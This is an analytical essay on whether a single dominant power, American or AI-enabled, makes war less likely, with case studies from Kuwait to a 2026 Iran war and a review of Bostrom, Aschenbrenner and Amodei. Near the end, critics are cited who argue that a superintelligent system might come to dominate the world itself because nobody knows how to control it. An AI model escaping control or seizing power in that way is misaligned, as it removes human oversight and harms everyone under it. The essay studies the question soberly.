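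Clauset then simulated many histories on the assumption that nothing had changed since 1823. In his model, a new war starts every 1.91 years on average, and its size is always drawn at random from the same distribution. Quiet stretches like the one after the Second World War occurred often enough in the simulations that the real one was unremarkable. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

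The peace may still reflect a real fall in the risk of war, because large wars are so rare that such a fall would take a very long time to show up in the data. If the risk of a world war had halved in 1945, Clauset's test would probably not have detected it yet. His result therefore doesn't justify confidence that the risk has fallen or that it hasn't. It justifies even less confidence about the effect of unipolarity, which has lasted about half as long as the peace he tested.

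In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård did find a change when they modelled the sizes of all 95 wars, not only the largest. They estimated that the distribution most likely shifted in 1950, after which wars tended to be less deadly. If they are right, the improvement began four decades before the system became unipolar.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how readily states resort to force. He divided the number of times states used force against one another by the number of pairs of states that had a realistic chance of fighting, such as neighbours. Apart from the world wars, this rate rose over most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It was unusually high during the Cold War and fell sharply around 1990. But he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow once they started.

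Braumoeller's result fits the arrival of unipolarity better than any other statistical result on the long peace, but he explained it by international orders rather than by the number of great powers. An order is a group of states that share rules and a leading power. He argued that orders reduce fighting among their members but often increase it between orders. The Cold War had two hostile orders, and the 1990s had only one. If he is right, a world with several great powers in a single order could be as peaceful as a world with one great power, and two orders would be dangerous even if one were much stronger than the other.

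### Other explanations for the peace

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious alternative to polarity as an explanation for peace. Great powers stopped fighting each other directly after the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops met in battle, and they did not start again when the number of poles changed. Nuclear weapons give a good reason why the United States has not fought Russia or China since then, and that reason was as strong in 1970 as in 2000. But nuclear deterrence does little to explain why wars also became rarer after 1990 between states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

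Norms against conquest may help explain those. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbade states to use force against each other's territory, and it has since become very rare for one state to absorb another entirely. However, Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) showed that states kept seizing small pieces of land, often hoping the victim would not think them worth a war. Davies and his co-authors judged Russia's invasion of Ukraine to be the first interstate conflict since the Second World War in which a major power sought both territory and a change of regime. The norm is thus older than unipolarity, and its worst violation came while many scholars still considered the system unipolar.

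The spread of democracy and trade matches the timing of the unipolar peace better. The number of democracies rose quickly from the mid-1970s to the 1990s, and world trade grew from less than 40 per cent of output in 1990 to about 60 per cent in 2008. Since the early 2010s, as conflicts have increased, democracy has weakened in many countries, though trade has stayed at roughly the same share of output.

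Democracy and open markets are hard to treat as alternative explanations to polarity, however, because American predominance probably encouraged both. Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell when Moscow stopped propping them up, and the United States then promoted elections and open markets from a position of unusual strength. The data do not show whether democracy would have spread without that predominance. If it would have, a study that ignores democracy will give polarity too much credit. But a study that compares only equally democratic periods will miss any peace that unipolarity brought by spreading democracy.

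Another explanation has more to do with the end of the US-Soviet rivalry in 1991 than with the unipolar system that followed. The United States and the Soviet Union had armed and funded opposite sides in civil wars across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Stathis Kalyvas and Laia Balcells, whom Wohlforth cites, found in a 2010 article that the end of this support changed how civil wars were fought, with fewer of the strong guerrilla movements that had depended on it. Two friendly great powers might also have stopped this support, and a unipole can still finance rebels, as the United States did in Syria.

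In *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace* (2017), Christopher Fettweis tried to separate the effects of American power from those of American activity. If the United States keeps the peace by being active, he reasoned, the world should become more violent when it does less. In the 1990s the United States cut military spending by about a quarter in real terms and brought most of its troops home from Europe, and armed conflict declined over the decade. Fettweis concluded that the peace did not depend on American policing. His test is a good one, but the cut was modest compared with a real withdrawal. The United States still spent far more on its military than any other country, and it maintained its security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia throughout.

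## What caused the wars fought under American predominance

Counting wars cannot show whether unipolarity caused the American wars since 1990 or merely allowed them. The difference should appear in what leaders knew, feared and decided. For each war, the relevant questions are whether the weaker state lacked a sponsor, whether that affected its decisions or American ones, and whether a rival great power would have prevented the fighting. Any answer to the last question is a judgement, because it concerns something that never happened. Monteiro thought the unipolar period was too short for a test, so he offered his own cases as illustrations.

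### Kuwait, 1991

Iraq lost the support of the Soviet Union, which had signed a friendship treaty with it in 1972 and supplied most of its heavy weapons. By 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West, and his government voted for the United Nations resolution that authorised force unless Iraq left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister who complained that Iraq no longer had a patron, said after the defeat that with Soviet backing "none of this would have happened".

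Aziz was explaining away a disaster, and he could have meant either that the Soviet Union would have deterred the American attack or that it would have stopped Saddam Hussein from taking Kuwait. Saddam knew he had no protector. In February 1990, six months before the invasion, he warned other Arab leaders that Soviet decline would let the United States act freely in the Gulf. He invaded anyway, with Iraq deep in debt after its war with Iran, and he didn't expect the Americans to fight. A week earlier, the American ambassador had told him that the United States had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait.

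The change mattered more in Washington. In November 1990 the United States began moving an armoured corps from Germany, where it had faced the Soviet army, to Saudi Arabia. It could hardly have moved the corps while it still feared a Soviet attack in Europe. But having forces to spare did not guarantee that the United States would use them, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, reportedly had to persuade President George H. W. Bush to do so.

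A strong Soviet Union would probably have prevented a war on the scale of the Gulf War, perhaps by restraining Iraq or by protecting it while it kept Kuwait. Scholars disagree about which American strategy the case illustrates. Monteiro attributes the war to defensive dominance, while Haro Karkour, who teaches international relations at Queen Mary University of London, cites Iraq's invasion as an example of what smaller states do when a unipole is disengaged.

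### Kosovo, 1999

In early 1999 Western governments demanded that Serbia restore self-government to Kosovo, a province with an Albanian majority, and admit NATO peacekeepers. Serbia refused, and NATO bombed it for 78 days without asking the Security Council for permission, because Russia would have vetoed the request.

Monteiro notes that Serbia's leaders counted on Russia to press NATO to stop. But on 6 May Russia agreed with the seven leading industrial democracies on a plan for United Nations peacekeepers, and by the middle of the month it was pressing Serbia to accept. Russia had defaulted on its debts the previous August and had little to gain from a long quarrel with the West. So the lack of a reliable sponsor helps explain why Serbia gave in, but not why it refused at first, which was partly because it overestimated how much Russia would help.

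Of the wars the United States fought in this period, NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia is the one a rival great power would most likely have prevented. NATO never attacked a European state during the Cold War, and it did not intervene when Soviet tanks entered Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. But a rival's protection of Serbia would not have brought peace to Kosovo, where Serbian forces were already fighting Albanian rebels and burning villages. Most of the roughly 850,000 Albanians who fled or were expelled left after the bombing began, so it is hard to say whether they would have been better off without it.

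### Afghanistan, 2001

Afghanistan fits Monteiro's theory badly, as Wohlforth objected. The Taliban had sheltered and refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, whose followers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September. The regime was not building nuclear weapons or testing how much territory the United States would let it take.

The Taliban had no sponsor to protect them when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had recognised their government, and Pakistan withdrew its support under American pressure. Russia helped the United States by arming the Taliban's Afghan enemies and accepting American bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, both former Soviet republics. Moscow would not have accepted those bases in 1985, so unipolarity made the invasion easier. But an American government would almost certainly have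 responded to the September 11 attacks in any system, although a rival might have confined the response to air strikes and raids.

Wohlforth's other objection is more serious for the theory. He asked how the incentives facing states could explain the long campaigns against insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq, which caused nearly all the casualties. One possible answer is that a country with no equal can keep fighting a failing war for twenty years. That explains why the United States could continue, but not why it wanted to or why Afghans kept fighting.

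The insurgents also got enough help from weaker states to keep fighting without a second superpower to sponsor them. The Taliban recovered in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state that American forces would not invade, and Iran supplied weapons to militias that attacked American troops in Iraq.

### Iraq, 2003

Like the Serbian leaders, Saddam expected support from other countries. Monteiro cites an American study of captured records and interviews, which found that he expected France or Russia to prevent the invasion. If that failed, he thought his army could inflict enough casualties to turn American voters against the war. France and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, but did little more once President George W. Bush had decided to invade.

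Saddam refused to back down partly because he thought he wasn't alone, which fits poorly with the argument that weak states resist because they know they are. The absence of a rival had a clearer effect on the American side. In the roundtable published by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro said that nobody in Washington had worried long about how Beijing would react to the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. If the Soviet Union of the 1980s had survived, with its advisers and equipment still in Iraq, few American presidents would have risked a march on Baghdad.

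But Iraq had lacked a sponsor since 1990, and the United States left Saddam in power for the next twelve years. The lack of a sponsor therefore cannot explain why the war came in 2003. The attacks of 11 September, mistaken intelligence and the beliefs of a few officials explain the timing much better. Karkour goes further and argues that Iraq, like Vietnam, resulted from decisions that leaders could have made differently, and that theories of polarity amount to historical determinism. But Monteiro's claim is weaker than the one Karkour criticizes, since Monteiro also leaves the choice of strategy open. Leaders can still choose freely when the absence of an equal power makes some choices much less dangerous.

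### Libya, 2011, and the comparison with Syria

When NATO attacked Libya, Muammar Gaddafi's government was trying to crush a revolt. It was not building nuclear weapons or threatening its neighbours. France and Britain pushed for intervention before the United States did. Russia and China could have vetoed the Security Council resolution that authorised force to protect civilians, but they abstained. Gaddafi had no sponsor, yet he had spent eight years improving his relations with the West rather than preparing to face the unipole alone.

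Syria's government faced a revolt the same spring, but it had foreign help. Russia and China vetoed resolutions against it, Iran sent money and fighters, and Russia's air force joined the war in 2015. The United States armed some rebels and bombed the Islamic State group on Syrian territory, but it attacked the government only briefly, in 2017 and 2018, and warned Russia first. President Bashar al-Assad remained in power until December 2024, when Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine and his army collapsed.

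The contrast between Libya and Syria is some of the best evidence that sponsors matter, and it comes from within the unipolar period. It also fits poorly with Monteiro's theory, because he did not expect a major power to rescue a distant client. But the two cases differed in other ways too. Syria had stronger air defences than Libya, the British parliament voted against joining an attack in 2013, and Americans had seen Libya fall apart after Gaddafi's death. Protection also did not bring peace to Syria, where the war killed several hundred thousand people, far more than the war in Libya.

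Soviet sponsorship did not protect Gaddafi from American attack during the Cold War. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in retaliation for a terrorist attack in Berlin. Libya bought its weapons from the Soviet Union, but the Soviets did not respond with force.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran both had nuclear programmes and quarrelled with the United States for decades. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the United States has not attacked it. Iran enriched uranium almost to weapons grade but did not build a bomb, and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. Other governments could easily conclude that they should build a nuclear weapon quickly.

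But North Korea was hard to attack long before its first nuclear test in 2006. Its artillery can reach Seoul, the South Korean capital, and the Clinton administration considered bombing its main reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead. Monteiro credits North Korea's success to its ability to hurt South Korea. North Korea also has a defence treaty with China, signed in 1961, and in 2024 it signed another with Russia. The United States didn't attack North Korea in the half century between the Korean armistice and the 2006 test, so the bomb alone cannot explain its later safety.

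Monteiro lists three causes of Iran's nuclear programme. He gives the most weight to the growing American presence in the region, which is the only one of the three that has much to do with unipolarity. The other two are the appointment in 1989 of a supreme leader who favoured nuclear work and the discovery after the Gulf War that Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme of its own.

For years Iran deterred attack in other ways, mainly through Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, whose rockets could strike Israeli cities. In 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders, destroyed much of its arsenal and bombed Iranian air defences, and Assad's government in Syria fell. The timing of the American attacks that followed fits the decline of these local deterrents better than the number of great powers, because Iran had lacked a great-power sponsor throughout.

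### American force in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration used force against three governments or movements that controlled a capital city.

| Dates | Target | American action |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2025 | Houthi movement, Yemen | Air campaign to stop attacks on shipping |
| June 2025 | Iran | Bombing of three nuclear sites, during an Israeli air campaign |
| January 2026 | Venezuela | Raid on Caracas and capture of President Nicolás Maduro |
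| From February 2026 | Iran | Air war with Israel, then a naval blockade and repeated exchanges of fire |

The raid on Venezuela followed months of lethal strikes on boats that the United States said were carrying drugs. Venezuela had Russian air defences and large Chinese loans. Russia and China condemned the raid, but neither sent forces to stop or reverse it. Monteiro had written in 2011 that governments such as Venezuela's had to be especially careful, because they could not start a nuclear programme so close to the United States without inviting an attack.

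Venezuela is weak evidence about unipolarity, though, because the United States treated its neighbours in much the same way when it had an equal. It invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, and in December 1989 it invaded Panama and took its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Florida to face drug charges. Soviet sponsorship did protect one weak state, Cuba, but only after the most dangerous nuclear crisis of the Cold War, which ended in 1962 when President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade in return for the removal of Soviet missiles.

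The war with Iran is much larger. Goel's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026) dates its start to 28 February, when American and Israeli aircraft carried out nearly 900 strikes and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said the aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Iran attacked Israel and American bases in the Gulf. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April. In June the two sides agreed to extend it while they negotiated, but the agreement broke down in July. By late July, the New York Times had reported that about 1,700 Iranian civilians had died.

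The stated aims closely match Monteiro's prediction of a preventive war against a weak state that might become a nuclear power. As he would also expect, the war involved an enemy of an American ally, Israel, which fought from the first day. It is less clear how isolated Iran was. It signed a partnership treaty with Russia in January 2025, but neither side promised to defend the other. Goel's timeline, which runs to 9 November, records no Russian or Chinese military action.

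Less visible help is harder to rule out. Tuzarapost's newsletter *US Strikes Commercial Vessel as President Trump Singles Out Underground Iranian Complex* (2026) reports that Trump was asked in late November whether Russia and China were giving Iran intelligence for attacks on American bases. He played down the possibility and said China was not heavily involved. His answer is poor evidence either way, because a president who says victory is near has reason to minimise outside help to the enemy.

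Iran also put pressure on the United States by closing the Strait of Hormuz. About a quarter of the oil shipped by sea had passed through the strait, according to Anadolu's *How the US-Israel war with Iran unfolded over 108 days* (2026). Energy prices rose, and in November the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, which Trump and his vice-president attributed partly to the war. Six days later Trump declared the war "militarily, effectively over". Voters and oil prices put more visible pressure on him than Russia or China did, though they had not kept him from starting the war.

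His declaration was premature. The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly*, citing the New York Times, reports that by the end of November the exchanges of fire were the most intense since the summer. Iranian officials privately admitted that they could not destroy American warships and did not want a return to all-out war, so Iran attacked merchant ships instead. The war had also spread. CBS News' *Iran says it will use all means to end U.S. blockade* reports that a truce in Yemen collapsed in July and that renewed fighting had killed more than 1,600 people.

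A rival great power would have prevented this war only if it had chosen to protect Iran. A second great power makes sponsorship possible, but not every state that wants a sponsor gets one. In April 1988, when the Soviet Union still existed, the American navy sank or crippled several Iranian vessels in a single day after an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate. The Soviet Union was then the main arms supplier of Iraq, Iran's enemy.

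### Kargil and Georgia

The unipole's role is harder to see in wars that other states start. India and Pakistan had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before the system became unipolar, so unipolarity did not cause the dispute behind the Kargil war of 1999. American predominance had more effect on how the war ended. On 4 July President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw its forces, and by 26 July they had left. India's counter-attacks were already driving them back, but Clinton's demand gave the Pakistani prime minister a way out of the war. Wohlforth expected a leading state to manage crises in this way.

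The United States had less success in Georgia. In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, but it set no date and offered no protection in the meantime. That August Georgia shelled the breakaway region of South Ossetia after days of skirmishes, and Russian forces drove deep into Georgia. An inquiry for the European Union found that Georgia had started the large-scale fighting and that Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence.

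Georgia's friendship with the United States may have contributed to its 2008 war with Russia. Georgian leaders seem to have hoped for more American support than they received. About 2,000 of their best soldiers were in Iraq when the war began, and the United States flew them home but did not fight. A weak state can therefore misjudge the unipole's support, as Serbia and Iraq misjudged Russia's.

### Rival readings of Ukraine

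Russia seized Crimea in 2014, backed an uprising in eastern Ukraine and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. Scholars who blame unipolarity for this war disagree about whether the United States had too much power or too little.

John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, argued in 2014 that the West had provoked Russia by expanding NATO and the European Union towards its borders. If he is right, the war in Ukraine is a delayed result of unipolarity, because no state in the 1990s was strong enough to stop the expansion. His argument fits Monteiro's claim that a major power will arm and resist when the unipole tries to change the order in that power's region. Jeffrey Taliaferro counted NATO's enlargement among the signs of American offensive dominance in Europe.

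The timing only partly supports the view that NATO's expansion led Russia to attack Ukraine. In early 2014 Ukrainian law ruled out joining any military alliance, and the crisis began over a trade agreement with the European Union. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, Russia protested but did not attack. Russia may have been too busy fighting in Ukraine, or Ukraine may matter far more to it. But if Ukraine matters more for reasons of history and identity, NATO's expansion cannot be the whole explanation.

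Others blame American weakness. They point to the mild sanctions after 2014, the disorderly retreat from Kabul in August 2021, and President Biden's statement that December that sending American troops to Ukraine was "not on the table". Brooks and Wohlforth's idea that Russia can win when it picks easy targets fits this view. But Russia had already massed troops on the Ukrainian border in the spring of 2021, before the retreat, and it invaded Georgia in 2008, when few people doubted American predominance. Biden also stayed out because he did not want to fight a nuclear-armed state, not because the United States lacked power. Washington had made the same choice over Hungary in 1956.

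A third group of explanations has little to do with polarity. In July 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He may also have feared that a successful democracy in Ukraine would encourage his opponents at home, or that Ukraine's army would soon be too strong to defeat, and he evidently expected a quick victory. Any of these could have led to war in a world with two or five great powers. But they have some connection to the end of bipolarity, because the Soviet collapse that left the United States without an equal also made Ukraine independent.

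Much of the evidence about why Russia invaded Ukraine is consistent with more than one explanation. Putin complained about NATO and denied that Ukraine was a real nation, often in the same speech. The best supported conclusion is that American predominance did not prevent the deadliest war in Europe since 1945, and that American weapons prolonged it by helping Ukraine survive and keep fighting, much as China prolonged the Korean War by saving North Korea from defeat.

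Karkour warns against treating the war in Ukraine as a test of American credibility over Taiwan, because American leaders wrongly saw the Vietnam War as a similar test.

### Korea, Vietnam and Soviet Afghanistan

The Cold War had at least three large wars of the kind the United States later fought in Iraq, which is evidence against the idea that a rival great power keeps weak states safe.

Soviet sponsorship helped start the Korean War. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin several times for permission to invade the South, and Stalin gave it in early 1950 after concluding that the United States would probably stay out. The Soviet Union supplied the tanks and helped plan the attack. Two to three million people died. Without a Soviet sponsor, Kim would probably not have attacked when he did, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about unprotected states.

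Sponsors placed firmer limits on the war in Vietnam. China sent about 320,000 soldiers to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, mostly engineers and anti-aircraft crews, and the Soviet Union supplied missiles and fighter aircraft. American leaders remembered China's intervention in Korea and never invaded the North. The sponsors therefore probably saved the North Vietnamese government, whereas no outside power saved Saddam Hussein's. But the United States still bombed the North for years and fought a huge ground war in the South, and more than a million Vietnamese died.

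Suez is a better example of restraint. Moscow threatened to retaliate against Britain, France and Israel, and Monteiro argues that this was partly why Washington made its allies withdraw. American leaders also had other reasons, including anger at being deceived and fear of losing Arab goodwill. The Soviet Union influenced the attackers through their own ally, the United States, which had the financial power to stop them.

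The Soviet and American wars in Afghanistan are close to the comparison of similar cases that Wohlforth asked for. Each power invaded the country, installed a friendly government and fought rural insurgents who had a refuge in Pakistan.

| | Soviet war | American war |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1979–1989 | 2001–2021 |
| Rival great power arming the insurgents | United States | None |
| Invader's soldiers killed | About 15,000 | About 2,500 |
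| Afghans killed (estimates) | 500,000 to 2 million | About 170,000 |

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan despite having a powerful rival, and that rivalry made the war deadlier. The United States sent the insurgents money and, from 1986, anti-aircraft missiles through Pakistan, partly because it wanted the Soviet Union to suffer heavy losses for the invasion. Nobody armed the Taliban on that scale when they fought the United States. The Taliban still won, but that war killed far fewer people than the Soviet one despite lasting twice as long.

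Polarity does not explain all of the difference. Soviet forces bombed and emptied whole districts to deprive the insurgents of food and shelter, while American commanders had more accurate weapons and usually tried harder to avoid killing civilians. The Soviet army might have been just as brutal without American interference. But the comparison suggests that a second great power can raise the human toll of a war if it fails to prevent it, and that although a unipole is freer to start wars, those wars may also be smaller.

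## The claim that one dominant AI power would lower the risk of war

Eight other states kept or acquired nuclear weapons despite American predominance after 1990, and the Taliban outlasted the American army. Some writers on AI expect a much greater imbalance. They think the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every task, could become too strong militarily for any rival to resist. They argue that everyone would be safer if the right country won.

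Few advocates of a single dominant AI power claim outright that it would make wars rarer. They worry more about arms races, conquest by a dictatorship or new weapons that could wipe out humanity, and they expect peace to follow if their side averts these dangers. They also disagree about who should dominate.

### Versions of the claim

The most general version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he described a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. One might form after a state or group got so far ahead in AI that it could stop everyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom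 called a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war. An agency that can stop every threat can also stop the states under it from fighting, so peace among them is true by definition, just as the absence of great-power war is under unipolarity. But a singleton need not be benign. Bostrom warned that if one turned bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it, and that creating one by force would be risky while opponents still had significant power. He also hoped a singleton might prevent disasters such as a single state using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. He was therefore arguing for some authority above the states, which gives little support to the predominance of any one of them.

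Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the United States and its democratic allies need a lead of perhaps two years in AI. He wrote that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at critical moments to make its systems safe. Once their victory was certain, the United States and its allies would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty between equals would collapse, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive lead within months.

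In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies. This "entente" would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Daily Maverick (2024) described his emphasis on Western military strength as surprising in an essay mostly about AI's benefits. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", which is close to wishing that the unipolar moment after the Cold War had never ended.

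He has since added detail and some caution. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that a coalition predominant in AI could contain autocracies as well as defend itself against them. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that its members defend one another, share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries, and admit new members until, ideally, the whole world had joined. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But he still warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His main fear is permanent dictatorship, whether it arises at home or through conquest, and he does not estimate how often his coalition would go to war.

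### A state, a coalition or a machine

Most scholars of polarity would not count Amodei's coalition as one great power, because its members would keep full authority over their own affairs. Brooks and Wohlforth did not count even the European Union as a pole. If the United States owned nearly all the computing power, the system would be unipolar, with the other members as American allies. If Britain, France and Japan had comparable AI of their own, the coalition would be an alliance of several great powers.

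Events in 2026 suggest that the allies would depend heavily on Washington and be closer to clients than partners, because they could lose access to AI models suddenly. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of friendly democracies, from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

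Until everyone joined the coalition, Amodei's plan would produce an order of AI-armed democracies and leave at least one powerful government outside it, which the democracies would be deliberately holding back. Braumoeller's account of rival orders implies that this arrangement would be less peaceful than the single order of the 1990s.

Research on polarity explains the choices of independent governments, so it would not apply if an AI system dominated the world by itself. Several critics think this is the most likely result of a race for dominance. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that racing for dominance was against America's interests because nobody knows how to control such a system, so no country would have won. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, made a similar point in *The Race to What?* (2026). He questioned the assumption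 that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength, the United States would still control it.

### Critics of a single AI power

Critics of American AI dominance tend to want shared rules, or a lead no larger than deterrence requires, and seldom call outright for several equal powers. Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough military and economic strength to defend themselves. But he doubts that an overwhelming advantage is achievable or safe, and he asks how China would react if the United States obtained one.

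The article *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, from the American magazine Current Affairs, accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like aggression to another and both end up less safe. Amodei himself argues that a country can defend itself against AI-designed drones and cyberattacks only if it has comparably powerful AI. If so, China needs AI as good as America's, however peaceful American intentions are.

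The same critic objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points out that the armed forces Amodei wants to strengthen had just invaded a sovereign country. Monteiro's count of American wars supports this objection, since the United States was a democracy during all of them. Amodei does worry that democracies will misuse AI, but mainly against their own citizens.

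The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* concentrates on legitimacy, arguing that countries that had no part in writing the rules are unlikely to cooperate with them, and that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules that cover only democracies will not be enough. Amodei would presumably reply that outsiders can join. But they would join on terms that others had set, which is how Organski thought rising powers became dissatisfied.

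China's government opposes American dominance for more obvious reasons. WYSO reports that the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", and that the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI. A government that is behind in AI will naturally argue against letting anyone win. Its statements are therefore poor evidence about which system is safer, but better evidence that Beijing would not readily accept an American victory.

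Bostrom, who was more inclined than most to favour a singleton, gives one of the best arguments for several powers. When one state in a divided world adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, better ideas can arrive from abroad and other states can overtake it. A singleton has no outside world to correct it. This argument is about escaping bad government, however, and could even conflict with peace, because Bostrom also lists possible invasion by other states as a correction. Amodei replies that several AI powers would not guarantee freedom either, because each might use AI to repress its own people so thoroughly that nobody could overthrow it.

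### The size of the lead

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). But it is unclear how far ahead a country must be to win. Aschenbrenner would like a two-year lead, though he thinks a few months might be enough if AI systems improved themselves very quickly. Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

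In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one or two years. It also argued that China could compensate by putting slightly worse AI into factories, drones and missile targeting sooner. Ten months later, WYSO said Chinese models were as capable as American ones by some measures. American agencies claimed that Chinese developers had extracted some of that ability from American models, which China denied.

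A lead in AI differs from the lead the United States had in 2000. A rival then would have needed decades to build comparable fleets and bases, whereas a rival in AI may be able to copy much of the leader's work. Amodei thinks the lead could still become permanent, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leading country may pull further ahead. Unless that happens, the dominant power that these arguments require may never exist, or may dominate only briefly.

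### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

If one state does get far ahead in AI, the relevance of the post-1990 record will depend mostly on nuclear weapons. If China, Russia and the other nuclear states can still deter an attack, the leader would be a unipole much like the United States in 2000. The pattern of those years could then recur, with no deliberate attack on a major power but frequent wars against minor ones.

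Aschenbrenner expects nuclear deterrence to fail. He imagines better sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile that is still launched. Amodei is less certain. He also mentions detecting submarines, along with influence operations against the people who run nuclear forces and cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks relying on deterrence is too dangerous.

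A first strike has to be almost perfect. In a hypothetical case, a country has 100 hidden mobile launchers, and an attacker's chance of destroying each one does not depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even a 99 per cent success rate would probably leave at least one launcher intact, and one missile can destroy a city. Missile defences might stop it, but the attacker would be risking millions of lives on a system it had never used in a nuclear war.

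The calculation understates the risk if one failure can disable every launcher at once. A cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders might do this, so Amodei's examples involving people and computers seem more worrying than better sonar. Governments can prepare for this too. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed and nobody answers the radio.

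Specialists in nuclear strategy have generally been more sceptical than Aschenbrenner. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, thought AI might make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, but doubted that it would give any government enough confidence to attack. The other side could respond with decoys, jamming and more weapons. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help states deceive sensors as well as improve them. Aschenbrenner is writing about a system much more capable than anything these writers had seen, and neither argument rules out such a system.

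People have claimed before that nuclear deterrence was ending. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Monteiro cites their article on his first page as a sign of American strength, but still lists Russia as a major power. An advantage in a computer model may not change how governments behave.

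Amodei also describes how a state might get around deterrence by using surveillance and propaganda to take control of another state so gradually that there was never a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Such a takeover would not appear in datasets of wars, because nobody would have died in battle.

### If deterrence failed

If a state could disarm every nuclear power, Russia, China and the rest would immediately become minor powers. That state would not immediately become a hegemon, because being able to defeat a country does not mean being able to direct its foreign policy, as the United States learned in Iraq. As long as the minor powers kept making their own decisions, Monteiro's theory would still apply, and it would predict wars between the unipole and countries much larger than Iraq or Serbia.

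The system would become a hierarchy, and fall outside his theory, only if the leader went on to control everyone. Wars between states might then end, but the history of Rome shows that rebellions can become more common.

| | United States after 1990 | AI leader, deterrence intact | AI leader, deterrence broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| States able to deter the leader | Eight | Eight or more | None |
| Leader's soldiers at risk in a small war | Dozens to thousands | Perhaps very few | Perhaps very few |
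| What Monteiro's theory implies | Frequent wars with minor powers | Frequent wars with minor powers | Wars with any state that resists; no prediction once the leader controls them all |

Aschenbrenner's deal looks weakest once the Americans are certain to win, which is when he wants them to promise noninterference. By then, nobody could punish them for breaking the promise. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Imperial China may have made such a promise believable to Korea, as Kang argued, but if China's neighbours were safe partly because they were hard to conquer, automated armies might remove that protection.

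### Wars against weaker states

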